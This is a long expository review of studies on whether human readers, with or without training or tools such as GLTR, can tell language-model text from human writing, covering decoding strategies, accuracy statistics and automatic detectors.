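# Can people tell language-model text from human writing? The GLTR, Ippolito, Clark and Jakesch studies

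## The test, the models and the scoring

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next, based on the words so far. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and picking again. In 2019 the output became fluent enough to pass for human writing, at least at a glance, and researchers began testing whether people could tell the difference.

A reader, meaning any participant in these studies, sees a passage and says whether a person or a model wrote it. The test descends from one that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a person converses by text and tries to work out whether the other party is a machine. In the newer version, the reader judges a finished text and cannot question its author. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) treats the task as a classification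 problem with two labels, "human-written" and "machine-generated".

The studies ran this test differently, which affects their results. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, gave university students 90 seconds to say which of five texts were real. Ippolito and colleagues set no time limit but revealed each text in stages, starting with 16 tokens (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step) and roughly doubling the excerpt until it reached 192. At each stage, readers guessed whether the text was definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine-written or definitely machine-written. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, kept that four-point scale and recruited crowdworkers, who are paid small sums for short online tasks. Anyone who answered "definitely human-written" had to say why, and everyone else had to say what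 would make the text seem more human. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, used the self-descriptions people write on job, dating and home-sharing sites, while most of the other work used news, stories or web pages.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and two kinds of question

Most of the early studies used GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company held back the full model because of "malicious applications", fearing that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI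 published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Both models continue the text they are given, so a researcher who wants a news article has to supply an opening that is likely to lead to one. Given only a first sentence, GPT-3 often produced replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. Researchers solved this by placing three complete sample articles before the headline.

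OpenAI based its decision to release the largest GPT-2 partly on surveys of how convincing people found its output. Solaiman and colleagues report that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed crowdworkers news stories that GPT-2 had generated from one opening sentence, and combined ratings of believability, accuracy and clarity into an index out of 10. The mean was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to go ahead. An earlier round used only the most readable stories, picked by hand. Readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, much the same as real *New York Times* articles.

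A credibility rating, however, measures whether readers believe a story, not whether they can tell that a machine wrote it. The survey behind the index did not ask who had written the article. Some respondents wrote that it might be "fake news", but none said that it lacked a human author. A reader may also recognise a football report as automatic and still believe the score. In figures that OpenAI gave six months after the announcement, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, and 83% found genuine *New York Times* articles credible. The 17% who did not find the genuine articles credible probably did not suspect a machine.

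A Brookings article on this research reports that readers noticed mistakes of grammar or fact in generated stories and still judged them authentic. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) conclude from their experiments that people largely cannot distinguish generated text from human writing. So far as that conclusion rests on credibility ratings, the ratings are not enough to support it. Readers who cannot tell the texts apart would be expected to rate them similarly, but so would readers who never considered whether a machine wrote them.

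In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) asked readers whether a human or a model had written each article. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 American readers per model then judged 25 articles, about half of them the human originals. Accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest, though it rose from 61% for the second smallest to 68% for the third. The 95% confidence interval for the largest model runs from 49% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

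Careless readers would also score about 50%, so Brown and colleagues ran the same quiz with a deliberately bad model. Its readers scored 86%, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the 52%. Readers could also answer "I don't know", which the accuracy figures exclude. Those answers made up 7.8% of the total for the largest model, and counting them as coin tosses would still give roughly 52%. Accuracy was also 52% for longer news stories of about 500 words, against 88% for the bad model.

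### How a model chooses its next token

The same model can produce very different prose depending on its decoding strategy, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. At every step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. When Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) always took the most probable token in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, almost three quarters of GPT-2's passages got stuck repeating a phrase.

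The obvious alternative is to draw each token at random, with the probability the model assigns to it. This also fails, because tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely together hold a good deal of the probability, so a long text will draw from them repeatedly. Holtzman and colleagues call these tokens the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. One of their samples, about whales stranded in Australia, includes a nonexistent migrating creature called the "umidauda".

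The usual remedies remove the tail or reduce its probability. For a simple example, suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and only five tokens can follow.

| Next token | Model's probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| salty | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| thin | 0.15 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| sweet | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
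| loud | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. With k = 2, it keeps "hot" and "salty". Their probabilities add up to 0.70, so dividing each by 0.70 brings the total back to 1 and gives 0.71 and 0.29.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, instead of a fixed number of tokens. Here p is 0.85. "Hot" and "salty" add up to only 0.70, so "thin" is kept too, which brings the total to exactly 0.85. Dividing the three probabilities by 0.85 gives 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18 (the sum is slightly over 1 because of rounding).

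Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while the number that nucleus sampling keeps depends on the shape of the distribution. If "hot" had a probability of 0.90, nucleus sampling would keep only that token, while top-k with k = 2 would also keep the second most likely token, however improbable it was. If a hundred tokens were about equally probable, top-k would still keep two, while nucleus sampling would keep about 85.

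Temperature works on the whole distribution. A setting of t raises every probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

Setting t = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting t = 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which favours the tokens that were already ahead. "Hot" rises from 0.50 to 0.77, and "loud" falls from 0.05 to under 0.01. Unlikely tokens become rare, but none disappears. Gehrmann and colleagues used texts generated at a temperature of 0.7, as did Clark and colleagues. Ippolito and colleagues compared top-k sampling with k = 40, nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, and sampling from the full distribution.

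All three remedies make "loud" soup rare or impossible, as intended. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why a cut-off works. It proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a true probability above zero, meaning that it could occur at that point in the language.

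Cutting out unlikely words makes the text more uniform. The model gave "hot" a probability of one half, but top-k picks it 71% of the time. Over a few hundred tokens, the most likely words become overrepresented. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make each step as uncertain as the model found it. Human-written web text had a perplexity of 12.38. Text drawn from GPT-2's full distribution had 22.73, so it was less predictable than human writing. Top-k with k = 40 gave 6.88, and adding a temperature of 0.7 lowered that to 3.48. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing regularly includes less probable words. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 gave 13.13, close to the human figure, so the uniformity of the text depends heavily on the rule and its setting. This matters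 when comparing studies because Ippolito and colleagues found that heavy cutting makes generated text harder for people to recognise and easier for automatic detectors, which are programs that do the same classification.

### Accuracy and agreement

The headline number in nearly all this work is accuracy, the share of texts that readers label correctly. Two other rates lie behind it. The true positive rate is the share of generated texts that readers call generated, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly call generated. On a balanced test, where half the texts are generated,

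$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(\text{true positive rate} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})\bigr).$$

A reader who answers "human" every time has true and false positive rates of 0% and scores 50%. A reader who answers "generated" every time has rates of 100% and also scores 50%, as does a reader who tosses a coin, on average. Chance level is therefore 50%, and a score near it doesn't show how readers chose their answers.

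Readers often leaned towards answering "human", which accuracy alone would not reveal. In Clark and colleagues' test with GPT-3 recipes, readers had an accuracy of 50% and a true positive rate of 34%. The formula then gives a false positive rate of about 34% too, so readers labelled about a third of the recipes as generated, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them.

The chance level also changes when the test is unbalanced. Only two of the five texts in each of Gehrmann and colleagues' rounds were human-written, so answering "human" every time would score 40% and answering "generated" every time would score 60%. Outside the laboratory, the mix can be even more uneven. A reader who flags 70% of generated texts and 30% of human ones is 70% accurate on a balanced test. But if only one text in ten is generated, then out of 1,000 texts the same reader correctly flags 70 and wrongly flags 270,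 so about four in five flags are wrong.

Some studies also report whether readers agree with one another. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They correct for chance because two people tossing coins would give the same answer half the time. Randomly paired raters in Ippolito and colleagues' study agreed on 59% of excerpts, only nine percentage points more than coin tosses would produce.

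High accuracy implies agreement, since two readers who each classify 90% of the texts correctly must give the same answer on at least 80% of them. But readers who agree are not necessarily accurate, because they can share a mistaken cue, a feature of the text that they take as a sign of who wrote it. If all readers label texts with spelling errors as machine-written and the rest as human, they will agree on every text. They will all score 50% if spelling errors are equally common in both kinds of writing, and less if people make more of them than models do.

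Something like this happens in practice, in a weaker form. Jakesch and colleagues found a kappa of 0.07 among readers whose accuracy was between 50% and 52%. That agreement is slight, but too high to be chance. Since the readers were hardly ever better than guessing, it had to come from cues that misled them together. The highest alpha in Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 tests was 0.11, in a group that judged stories after extra instructions and was 50% accurate. The effect can be far stronger for single texts than on average. Brown and colleagues' readers had the most trouble identifying a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church. Their accuracy was 12%, meaning that nearly nine in ten of those who gave a verdict said a person had written it.

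## The case that readers can be helped or taught

A score near 50% can mean that generated text contains no signs of its origin, or that it contains signs readers miss. Those who think readers can be helped hold the second view, and they have a good argument based on decoding strategies. A rule that strongly favours likely tokens makes text more predictable than human writing, and anyone with a language model can measure this predictability. Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR to show readers that measurement. They also point out that a forger could evade it by making the model pick unlikely words more often, but the text would become less coherent, and readers might then notice something wrong without any tool.

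### GLTR's three tests and four colours

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) runs a text through a language model and records how well the model would have predicted each word. The public version used the smallest GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Gehrmann and colleagues expect the method to work even when a different model wrote the text, as long as that model is large and favours likely words.

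The tool applies three tests at each word. Suppose the text reads "The soup was too thin", with the same five probabilities as in the earlier example. The first test takes the probability of the word that actually appears, here 0.15. The second takes its rank, here third. The third disregards the word itself and measures how uncertain the prediction was, using its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log_2 p(w)$$

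For the soup, this comes to 1.92 bits. If "hot" had a probability of 0.90 and the other four words shared the rest equally, it would be 0.67 bits. A long run of low values means that the model repeatedly gives most of the probability to very few words, which is more typical of a model's writing than of a person's.

The reader mostly sees the second test. GLTR colours a word green if it ranks among the model's 10 most likely, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. A passage about unicorns in the Andes, written by the largest GPT-2, was almost entirely green and yellow, with no purple. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple. Across all the samples, words outside GPT-2's top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts as in the generated ones.

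Gehrmann and colleagues first checked that the colours could help distinguish generated text from human text without a reader. They took 50 texts from each of six sources, three human and three generated, and trained a simple classifier on the share of words in each colour. It reached an AUC of 0.87 on sources it had not seen. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random generated text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that only counted which words occurred reached 0.63.

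Thirty-five volunteers from a university class on language processing then judged five texts without the overlay, heard a short tutorial and judged five more with it. Each set contained two GPT-2 texts, two *New York Times* texts and one by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s program for reporting local sports results and elections. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

The unaided students did worse than the 60% that answering "generated" every time would have earned, and the aided ones beat it by about 12 points. This also helps with another worry, that the tutorial merely made the students more suspicious. A reader who trusts a share *s* of the texts, picked at random, has an expected accuracy of

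$$0.4s + 0.6(1-s) = 0.6 - 0.2s,$$

which can't exceed 60% however suspicious the reader becomes. The students with the overlay must therefore have been telling some of the texts apart. The unaided figure is less secure, since the reported trust rates (56.0% of all texts, 68.6% of Heliograf's and 51.4% of GPT-2's) imply an accuracy of about 47% rather than 54.2%.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the colours. The aided round always came second, after the tutorial, and no control group did a second round without the overlay. Gehrmann and colleagues assigned texts to rounds at random, so the second set wasn't systematically easier, but practice may have helped. The conditions also suited the tool, since the generated example in the tutorial came from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, the same setting as two of the three generated texts in each round. They hoped that GLTR would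 also teach people what to look for, but they did not test the students again without the overlay, so the study gives little evidence about whether readers can be taught, though it is evidence that they can be helped.

### Ten examples and a group of students

Ippolito and colleagues tried teaching readers to recognize generated text. Their first readers, crowdworkers, were right only about half the time, even when they had seen all 192 tokens of a passage. Over 70% of their "definitely" answers were "definitely human-written", although half the passages were generated.

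Ippolito and colleagues then gave the task to university students, after going through ten hand-picked examples with them as a group, four human and six generated. One of the generated examples drifts from an interview about politics to the claim that a honeymoon with a convicted criminal is a felony. With no other guidance, the students labeled 71.4% of the full passages correctly. Their "definitely" answers were split almost evenly between the two labels. Most students began with "possibly human-written" and needed more text to settle on "machine" than on "human", as one would expect if the signs of machine text are occasional mistakes.

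All of the students saw the ten examples and none of the crowdworkers did, but the examples may not explain the whole gap of about 20 points, because the groups differed in more than training. To check attention, Ippolito and colleagues hid an instruction to pick a particular answer in a tenth of the questions. The students followed it 91.8% of the time and the crowdworkers 83%. When Clark and colleagues later trained crowdworkers on GPT-3's texts, which were harder to identify, accuracy rose only to about 55%.

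Ippolito and colleagues also note that their best readers reached 85% or more. This is weak evidence that people can do very well at the task, because everyone above 85% in their list of 22 students had judged 14 full-length passages or fewer. One student's score of 84.6% on 40 passages is more impressive, but the student who judged the most passages, 83, scored 61.3%.

Even the low agreement between readers, 59% for random pairs, gives this view some support. Two readers who are each right 71.4% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.714² + 0.286² of the passages, also 59%. If the students' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would have been right about 80% of the time.

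### What readers notice and what detectors notice

The study's main finding concerns the decoding strategy used to generate the passages. Ippolito and colleagues trained a separate detector for each strategy by fitting BERT to more than 200,000 generated and 200,000 human passages. They then compared each detector with the students on passages of 192 tokens.

| Decoding strategy | Students' accuracy | BERT detector's accuracy |
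|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Full distribution | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to identify and the easiest for the detector. The students' scores for top-k and nucleus sampling differed by 13 points, but half of each score comes from human passages drawn from the same pool, so the share of generated passages they caught must have differed by roughly 26 points. However, the students made only 74 to 87 judgements on each kind of generated text. Ippolito and colleagues also treat nucleus and full-distribution text as equally hard for readers, despite the 6-point difference between them.

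People and detectors respond to different faults. When GPT-2 samples from the full distribution, it sometimes picks a very unlikely word and continues from it, which produces contradictions and changes of subject. Readers quickly notice these. In one passage that the students caught and the detector missed, Atlanta had become the "information hub of the nation's capital". Top-k sampling rules out most such choices, but it uses common words too often. At the first generated token, top-k put 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while human text and the other two strategies needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. A reader can't see that in a paragraph, but a program that has processed several hundred thousand passages can. For instance, the students judged a fluent passage about the growth of art academies to be human writing, but the detector correctly identified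 it as generated.

Some of the detectors' success with top-k came from the first token. When GPT-2 starts without a prompt, top-k always picks that token from the same 40, so a detector could be about 90% accurate after reading two tokens. Prompting GPT-2 with one token of human text cut this to about 65%. The scores in the table come from passages with such a prompt, so the detectors' advantage on longer texts doesn't depend on this shortcut.

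The detectors could also fail on text sampled differently from their training text. The one trained on top-k text scored 90.1% on new top-k passages, 57.1% on nucleus passages and 43.8% on full-distribution passages, which is worse than guessing. The one trained on full-distribution text scored 81.7% on new full-distribution passages and 47.8% on top-k. Perplexity figures from Holtzman and colleagues may explain these failures. They show that human writing is less predictable than top-k text and more predictable than full-distribution text. A detector that has learned to treat predictable text as generated will therefore misclassify full-distribution text, and one that has learned the opposite will misclassify top-k text. The detector trained on nucleus text scored between 78% and 81% on all three kinds. Nucleus text is about as predictable as human writing, so this detector must have learned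 to use something other than predictability.

GLTR's overlay gives readers statistical evidence that they can't gather themselves, and it should be most useful on top-k text, where they most need help. But text sampled from the full distribution would probably mislead readers who have learned that green means "machine", because it should show more red and purple than human writing does.

Ippolito and colleagues trained a classifier on counts of words in four rank ranges, modelled on GLTR's, and got an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56, compared with the 0.87 that Gehrmann and colleagues reported. They attributed the difference to the human texts. Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles, while Ippolito and colleagues used web pages like those on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. The original classifier may therefore have been detecting differences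 in genre as much as differences between human and machine writing.

This objection makes it hard to explain the top-k result. Top-k with k = 40 never picks a word that the model ranks below 40th, and Ippolito and colleagues ranked the words with the same model that had written the passages. They should therefore have counted almost no words ranked beyond 100th in top-k text and many in human text, whatever its genre. That difference alone should have separated the two, yet the AUC was 0.52. The objection is more convincing for the other two strategies, which do pick low-ranked words and scored 0.55 and 0.56.

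The second objection is Ippolito and colleagues' prediction that the colour-coding was unlikely to stay useful as models learned to write good text without statistical oddities. They expected automatic detectors to outperform people by a growing margin as researchers trained the detectors on more data, and they saw no obvious way to improve people's ability to spot generated text.

### Detectors in 2025, and readers who use them

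The forecast about detectors has held up well. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The error rates below use a cut-off at the middle of each detector's scale.

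| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Generated texts missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Pangram would score about 99% on a balanced test, while Ippolito and colleagues' students scored 71.4% on much weaker text. The last row supports Ippolito and colleagues' warning about brittleness. The RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2's output, and six years later it labelled nearly everything as generated. Even with the cut-off tuned for each genre, it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts.

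The newer detectors have limits too. When Jabarian and Imas ran the generated texts through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites them to avoid detection, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Results also depend on the test set. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, pooled ten public collections, some of which contain deliberately disguised texts. EditLens, another Pangram detector, caught 58% of the generated texts in this pool when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the human ones. Some readers also match the best detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a group of practised users who did so.

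If a detector is right 99% of the time, the reader could just adopt its verdict, so a visual aid or an explanation is useful mainly if it helps the reader catch the detector's mistakes. Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ExaGPT*. Four people trained in language processing saw a detector's verdicts with the evidence for them and judged whether each verdict was correct. Half the verdicts were wrong. The participants were right 57.3% of the time with evidence based on GLTR's features and 61.5% of the time with ExaGPT, which shows similar phrases from known human and generated texts.

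These scores are much lower than GLTR's 72.3%, but the test was harder. The texts came from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and another newer model, and in half the cases the detector itself had reached the wrong answer from the same evidence. Each method also received only 96 judgements. ExaGPT beat the GLTR features by four judgements, and 57.3% is not clearly better than guessing.

Two experiments in Japan gave students a chatbot's opinion instead. In both, the students estimated what percentage of a news article a model had written, and their accuracy was 100% minus the size of the error. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, showed students GPT-4's estimates for 30 articles: ten by people, ten by GPT-2 and ten begun by a person and continued by GPT-2. Seeing these estimates raised accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4%, while seeing other students' estimates raised it from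 71.3% to 72.7%. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, but the students gave GPT-4's nearly twice as much weight.

The follow-up, *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), let 158 students bid for the chance to consult GPT-4o or to chat with another student. They bid more for GPT-4o, but it helped them no more than the other student did. On articles written partly by GPT-4o, the scores of students with access to the chatbot rose only from 67.4% to 67.7%, and they would have scored 72.5% by answering "50" every time. GPT-4o with a short instruction is a poor substitute for a dedicated detector, so the study is better evidence of what people will trust than of how much a good tool could help them.

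*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It addresses the problem that a model can often recognise generated text without being able to explain it usefully. A model judging the texts itself was 76.4% accurate, while people were close to chance. The researchers collected readers' actual decisions and used them to train a model to write explanations that led people to the right answer. With these explanations, readers correctly identified 63.0% of the generated texts, compared with 45% to 49% with the other kinds of model-written explanation tested. When the researchers replaced the human decisions with a model's, overall accuracy was 55.3%, more than eight points lower than with the human ones. Readers did better when an explanation pointed to specific phrases.

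Other recent tools share GLTR's aim, but their makers have mostly evaluated the explanations, which doesn't show whether readers get better at the task. Creo and Ranganath compared their detector's comments with human annotations for qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. In *NotAI.AI*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used two models to check whether explanations matched the detector's evidence, and the models rated at least 94.5% of them as matching.

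The best-designed experiment on teaching readers without a tool is *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), which has the control group that the early studies lacked. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to learn the answer after each pair or only at the end. Those who got immediate feedback learned to tell the texts apart and became better at judging when they could not. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone, because the reader knows that exactly one is generated. Feedback may not be enough for the harder task. Ippolito and colleagues' crowdworkers also learned after each passage whether they had been right, and their accuracy stayed near 50%.

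## The case that ordinary readers cannot tell

Most people who come across generated text have no tutorial or coloured overlay to help them spot it. Clark and colleagues tested readers without either and found that those who judged GPT-3's texts did no better than guessing. They recruited 780 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with a good record on more than 1,000 earlier tasks, and paid each $1.25 to judge five passages. Each person saw one kind of text (stories, news articles or recipes), with human writing mixed with the output of one model (GPT-2 or GPT-3), so 130 people worked on each of the six combinations.

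The passages were a little over 100 words long. All the stories began "Once upon a time", and the human-written ones came from a Reddit writing forum. The human news articles came from local newspapers and the recipes from a large web collection. The models received three human-written samples of the same kind before generating each text. Clark and colleagues rejected almost a fifth of the crowdworkers across their experiments, some for copying their explanations from the passage, so random clicking is unlikely to explain the result.

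Readers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure comes from 1,950 judgements, with a margin of error of about two points, so the average reader had almost no ability to tell GPT-3's text from human writing. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, choosing a "definitely" answer about half the time with each. In the GPT-3 tests, they answered "human" about two thirds of the time.

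### Three short trainings

Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new crowdworkers and trained them briefly before the GPT-3 task. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes and to be wary of judging by grammar, spelling or style. Another group judged three practice passages and, after each one, saw the right answer and a short explanation. The last group saw the same three passages, each paired with a passage from the other source (human or machine) for the same prompt, and had to say which of the two was machine-generated.

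| Model and training | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall accuracy | "Human" answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, none | 62% | 57% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-3, none | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-3, instructions | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-3, examples | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-3, paired comparison | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% | 52% | 53% |

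Only training with examples produced a significant gain overall, and no type of training produced one for any single kind of text. The second finding is weaker evidence against training than it seems, because Clark and colleagues were making many comparisons and so used a significance threshold 15 times stricter than usual. With examples, accuracy rose by 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news.

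The examples changed how people read. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 comments from untrained readers and 150 from readers who had seen examples. The share about what the text said rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Readers who had seen examples also called fewer texts human. With stories, they caught 53% of the generated ones instead of 36%, and the accuracy formula implies that they still wrongly flagged about 40% of the human ones, so the examples did more than make them suspicious. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected a belief that machines can't write anything creative. However, confidence rose much more than accuracy, with "definitely" answers up by about 14 points and accuracy up by fewer than six.

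People who build language models often treat human ratings as the gold standard for judging the output, but these ratings commonly come from untrained crowdworkers who see only a few texts. Clark and colleagues recommend moving away from such ratings. They advise researchers who must use them to train the raters with examples and ask for reasons, and they consider it better still to test whether a text is useful to someone instead of whether it seems human. The experiment supports this conclusion about research methods well, though it is a narrower claim than "people cannot tell".

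### What five judgements can show

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what people could learn. No training had more than three practice items, whereas Ippolito and colleagues' more successful students had gone through ten examples. Clark and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rewrite texts to make them more human, but fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected over half of the work. Mechanical Turk may be a poor place to teach a difficult skill, at least at those rates of pay.

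The test also could not distinguish a skilled reader from a lucky guesser. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five, so if all 390 untrained readers of GPT-3 text had guessed, about 12 would have had a perfect score.

The spread of scores gives a rough check on how common such experts were. Clark and colleagues report that examples raised scores by 5.6 points on average, a quarter of a standard deviation. The standard deviation must therefore have been about 22 points, which is what we would expect if every reader had guessed by tossing a coin five times. If one reader in ten had been 90% accurate and the rest had guessed, the standard deviation would have been about 25 points. Skilled readers were probably rare in this group, though a few could have gone unnoticed.

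### Seventeen rounds of feedback

The Czech experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* gave people more practice. Each participant judged 17 pairs of passages. The two passages in a pair, each about 100 words long, continued the same text, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group showed no clear trend.

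Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average. Without feedback, people did worst when they were most certain, and were right less than half the time when they chose the top of the seven-point confidence scale. A few of them were wrong so consistently that they had probably settled on a false rule. No one in the feedback group showed that pattern, presumably because the corrections led them to drop such rules.

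These scores are not directly comparable with those of Clark and colleagues, because pairs are easier than single texts. A standard model gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, that these impressions are normally distributed for both kinds of text, and that the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. A reader who picks the more machine-like text of a pair, or who judges single texts against a threshold halfway between the averages, will then score

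$$\text{pairs: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{single texts: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. On this model, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, and 55.4% to about 54%. Feedback would still have helped, but by seven points or so instead of ten.

The generated texts may also have been unusually easy to learn to recognise. The printed sample says over and over that a mushroom expert called Patrik loves mushrooms, including their smell, shape and colours and how they appear after rain. The researchers had set the temperature to 0, so GPT-4o always chose the most probable token. Holtzman and colleagues found that the same rule sent GPT-2 into loops. A reader who had seen a few such passages would know to look for this repetition. Most of the participants were also university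 graduates from a pool of volunteers for language experiments. Feedback has helped less in other studies. For example, Jakesch and colleagues' readers of online self-descriptions did little better with it.

Clark and colleagues' result holds for people who judge a few short texts and never find out the answers, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to tell model text from human writing.

### Thirty later studies

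*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, April 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise generated text, images or voices. Only two of its 24 accuracy estimates for text are clearly above chance, which appears to strongly support the view that ordinary readers cannot tell generated text from human writing.

The count depends on an odd statistical choice. Ramos put a 95% confidence interval around each estimate and took the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each of them had judged. With *n* readers, the interval lies above 50% only if

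$$\text{accuracy} > 0.5 + \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Eight readers would need to be 85% accurate to count as above chance, and five of the text studies had between five and eight readers. With two or three readers, the required accuracy is over 100%, so even a perfect score would not count. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their results don't count as above chance. The results of two poets who both picked out the generated poem don't count either, though that is reasonable because two correct guesses prove little.

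The rule affects larger studies too. Sixty-three university lecturers recognised 57% of generated academic texts and 64% of human ones, an average of about 60%, but the rule required 62%. Treating every judgement as independent would err in the other direction, because a reader fooled by one text is likely to be fooled by similar ones. A proper analysis would account for both readers and judgements, but Ramos notes that most of the studies didn't publish each reader's score.

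Two out of 24 is therefore probably too low, although many of the scores are poor however one counts them. Researchers in 17 of the 30 studies, across all three media, reported no confidence that people did better than chance. Sixty master's students in education, for instance, were 49.9% accurate on school essays.

One of the two text estimates that did pass comes from 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly judged 66% of narrative texts in their own language. The other comes from a study of typed conversations, in which participants were right 85% of the time if they had been told that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% of the time if they hadn't. Nearly every experiment in this field gives readers that warning, which they usually don't get in everyday life.

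### News and fiction in 2026

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude from 2,318 judgements of news fragments that people cannot tell generated text from human writing. Participants rated each fragment on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings of generated and human-written fragments did not differ significantly. But about 98% of the fragments were generated. If participants saw them in that proportion, fewer than 50 judgements were of human-written fragments, too few to rule out an accuracy of 55% or so. The reported participant numbers are also hard to believe, because 1,054 people rating at least five fragments each would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

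*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,438 judgements by 504 people on the same online platform. They recognised 58.4% of the generated fragments, but this is a true positive rate, which doesn't show whether they could tell the texts apart unless the matching false positive rate is also known.

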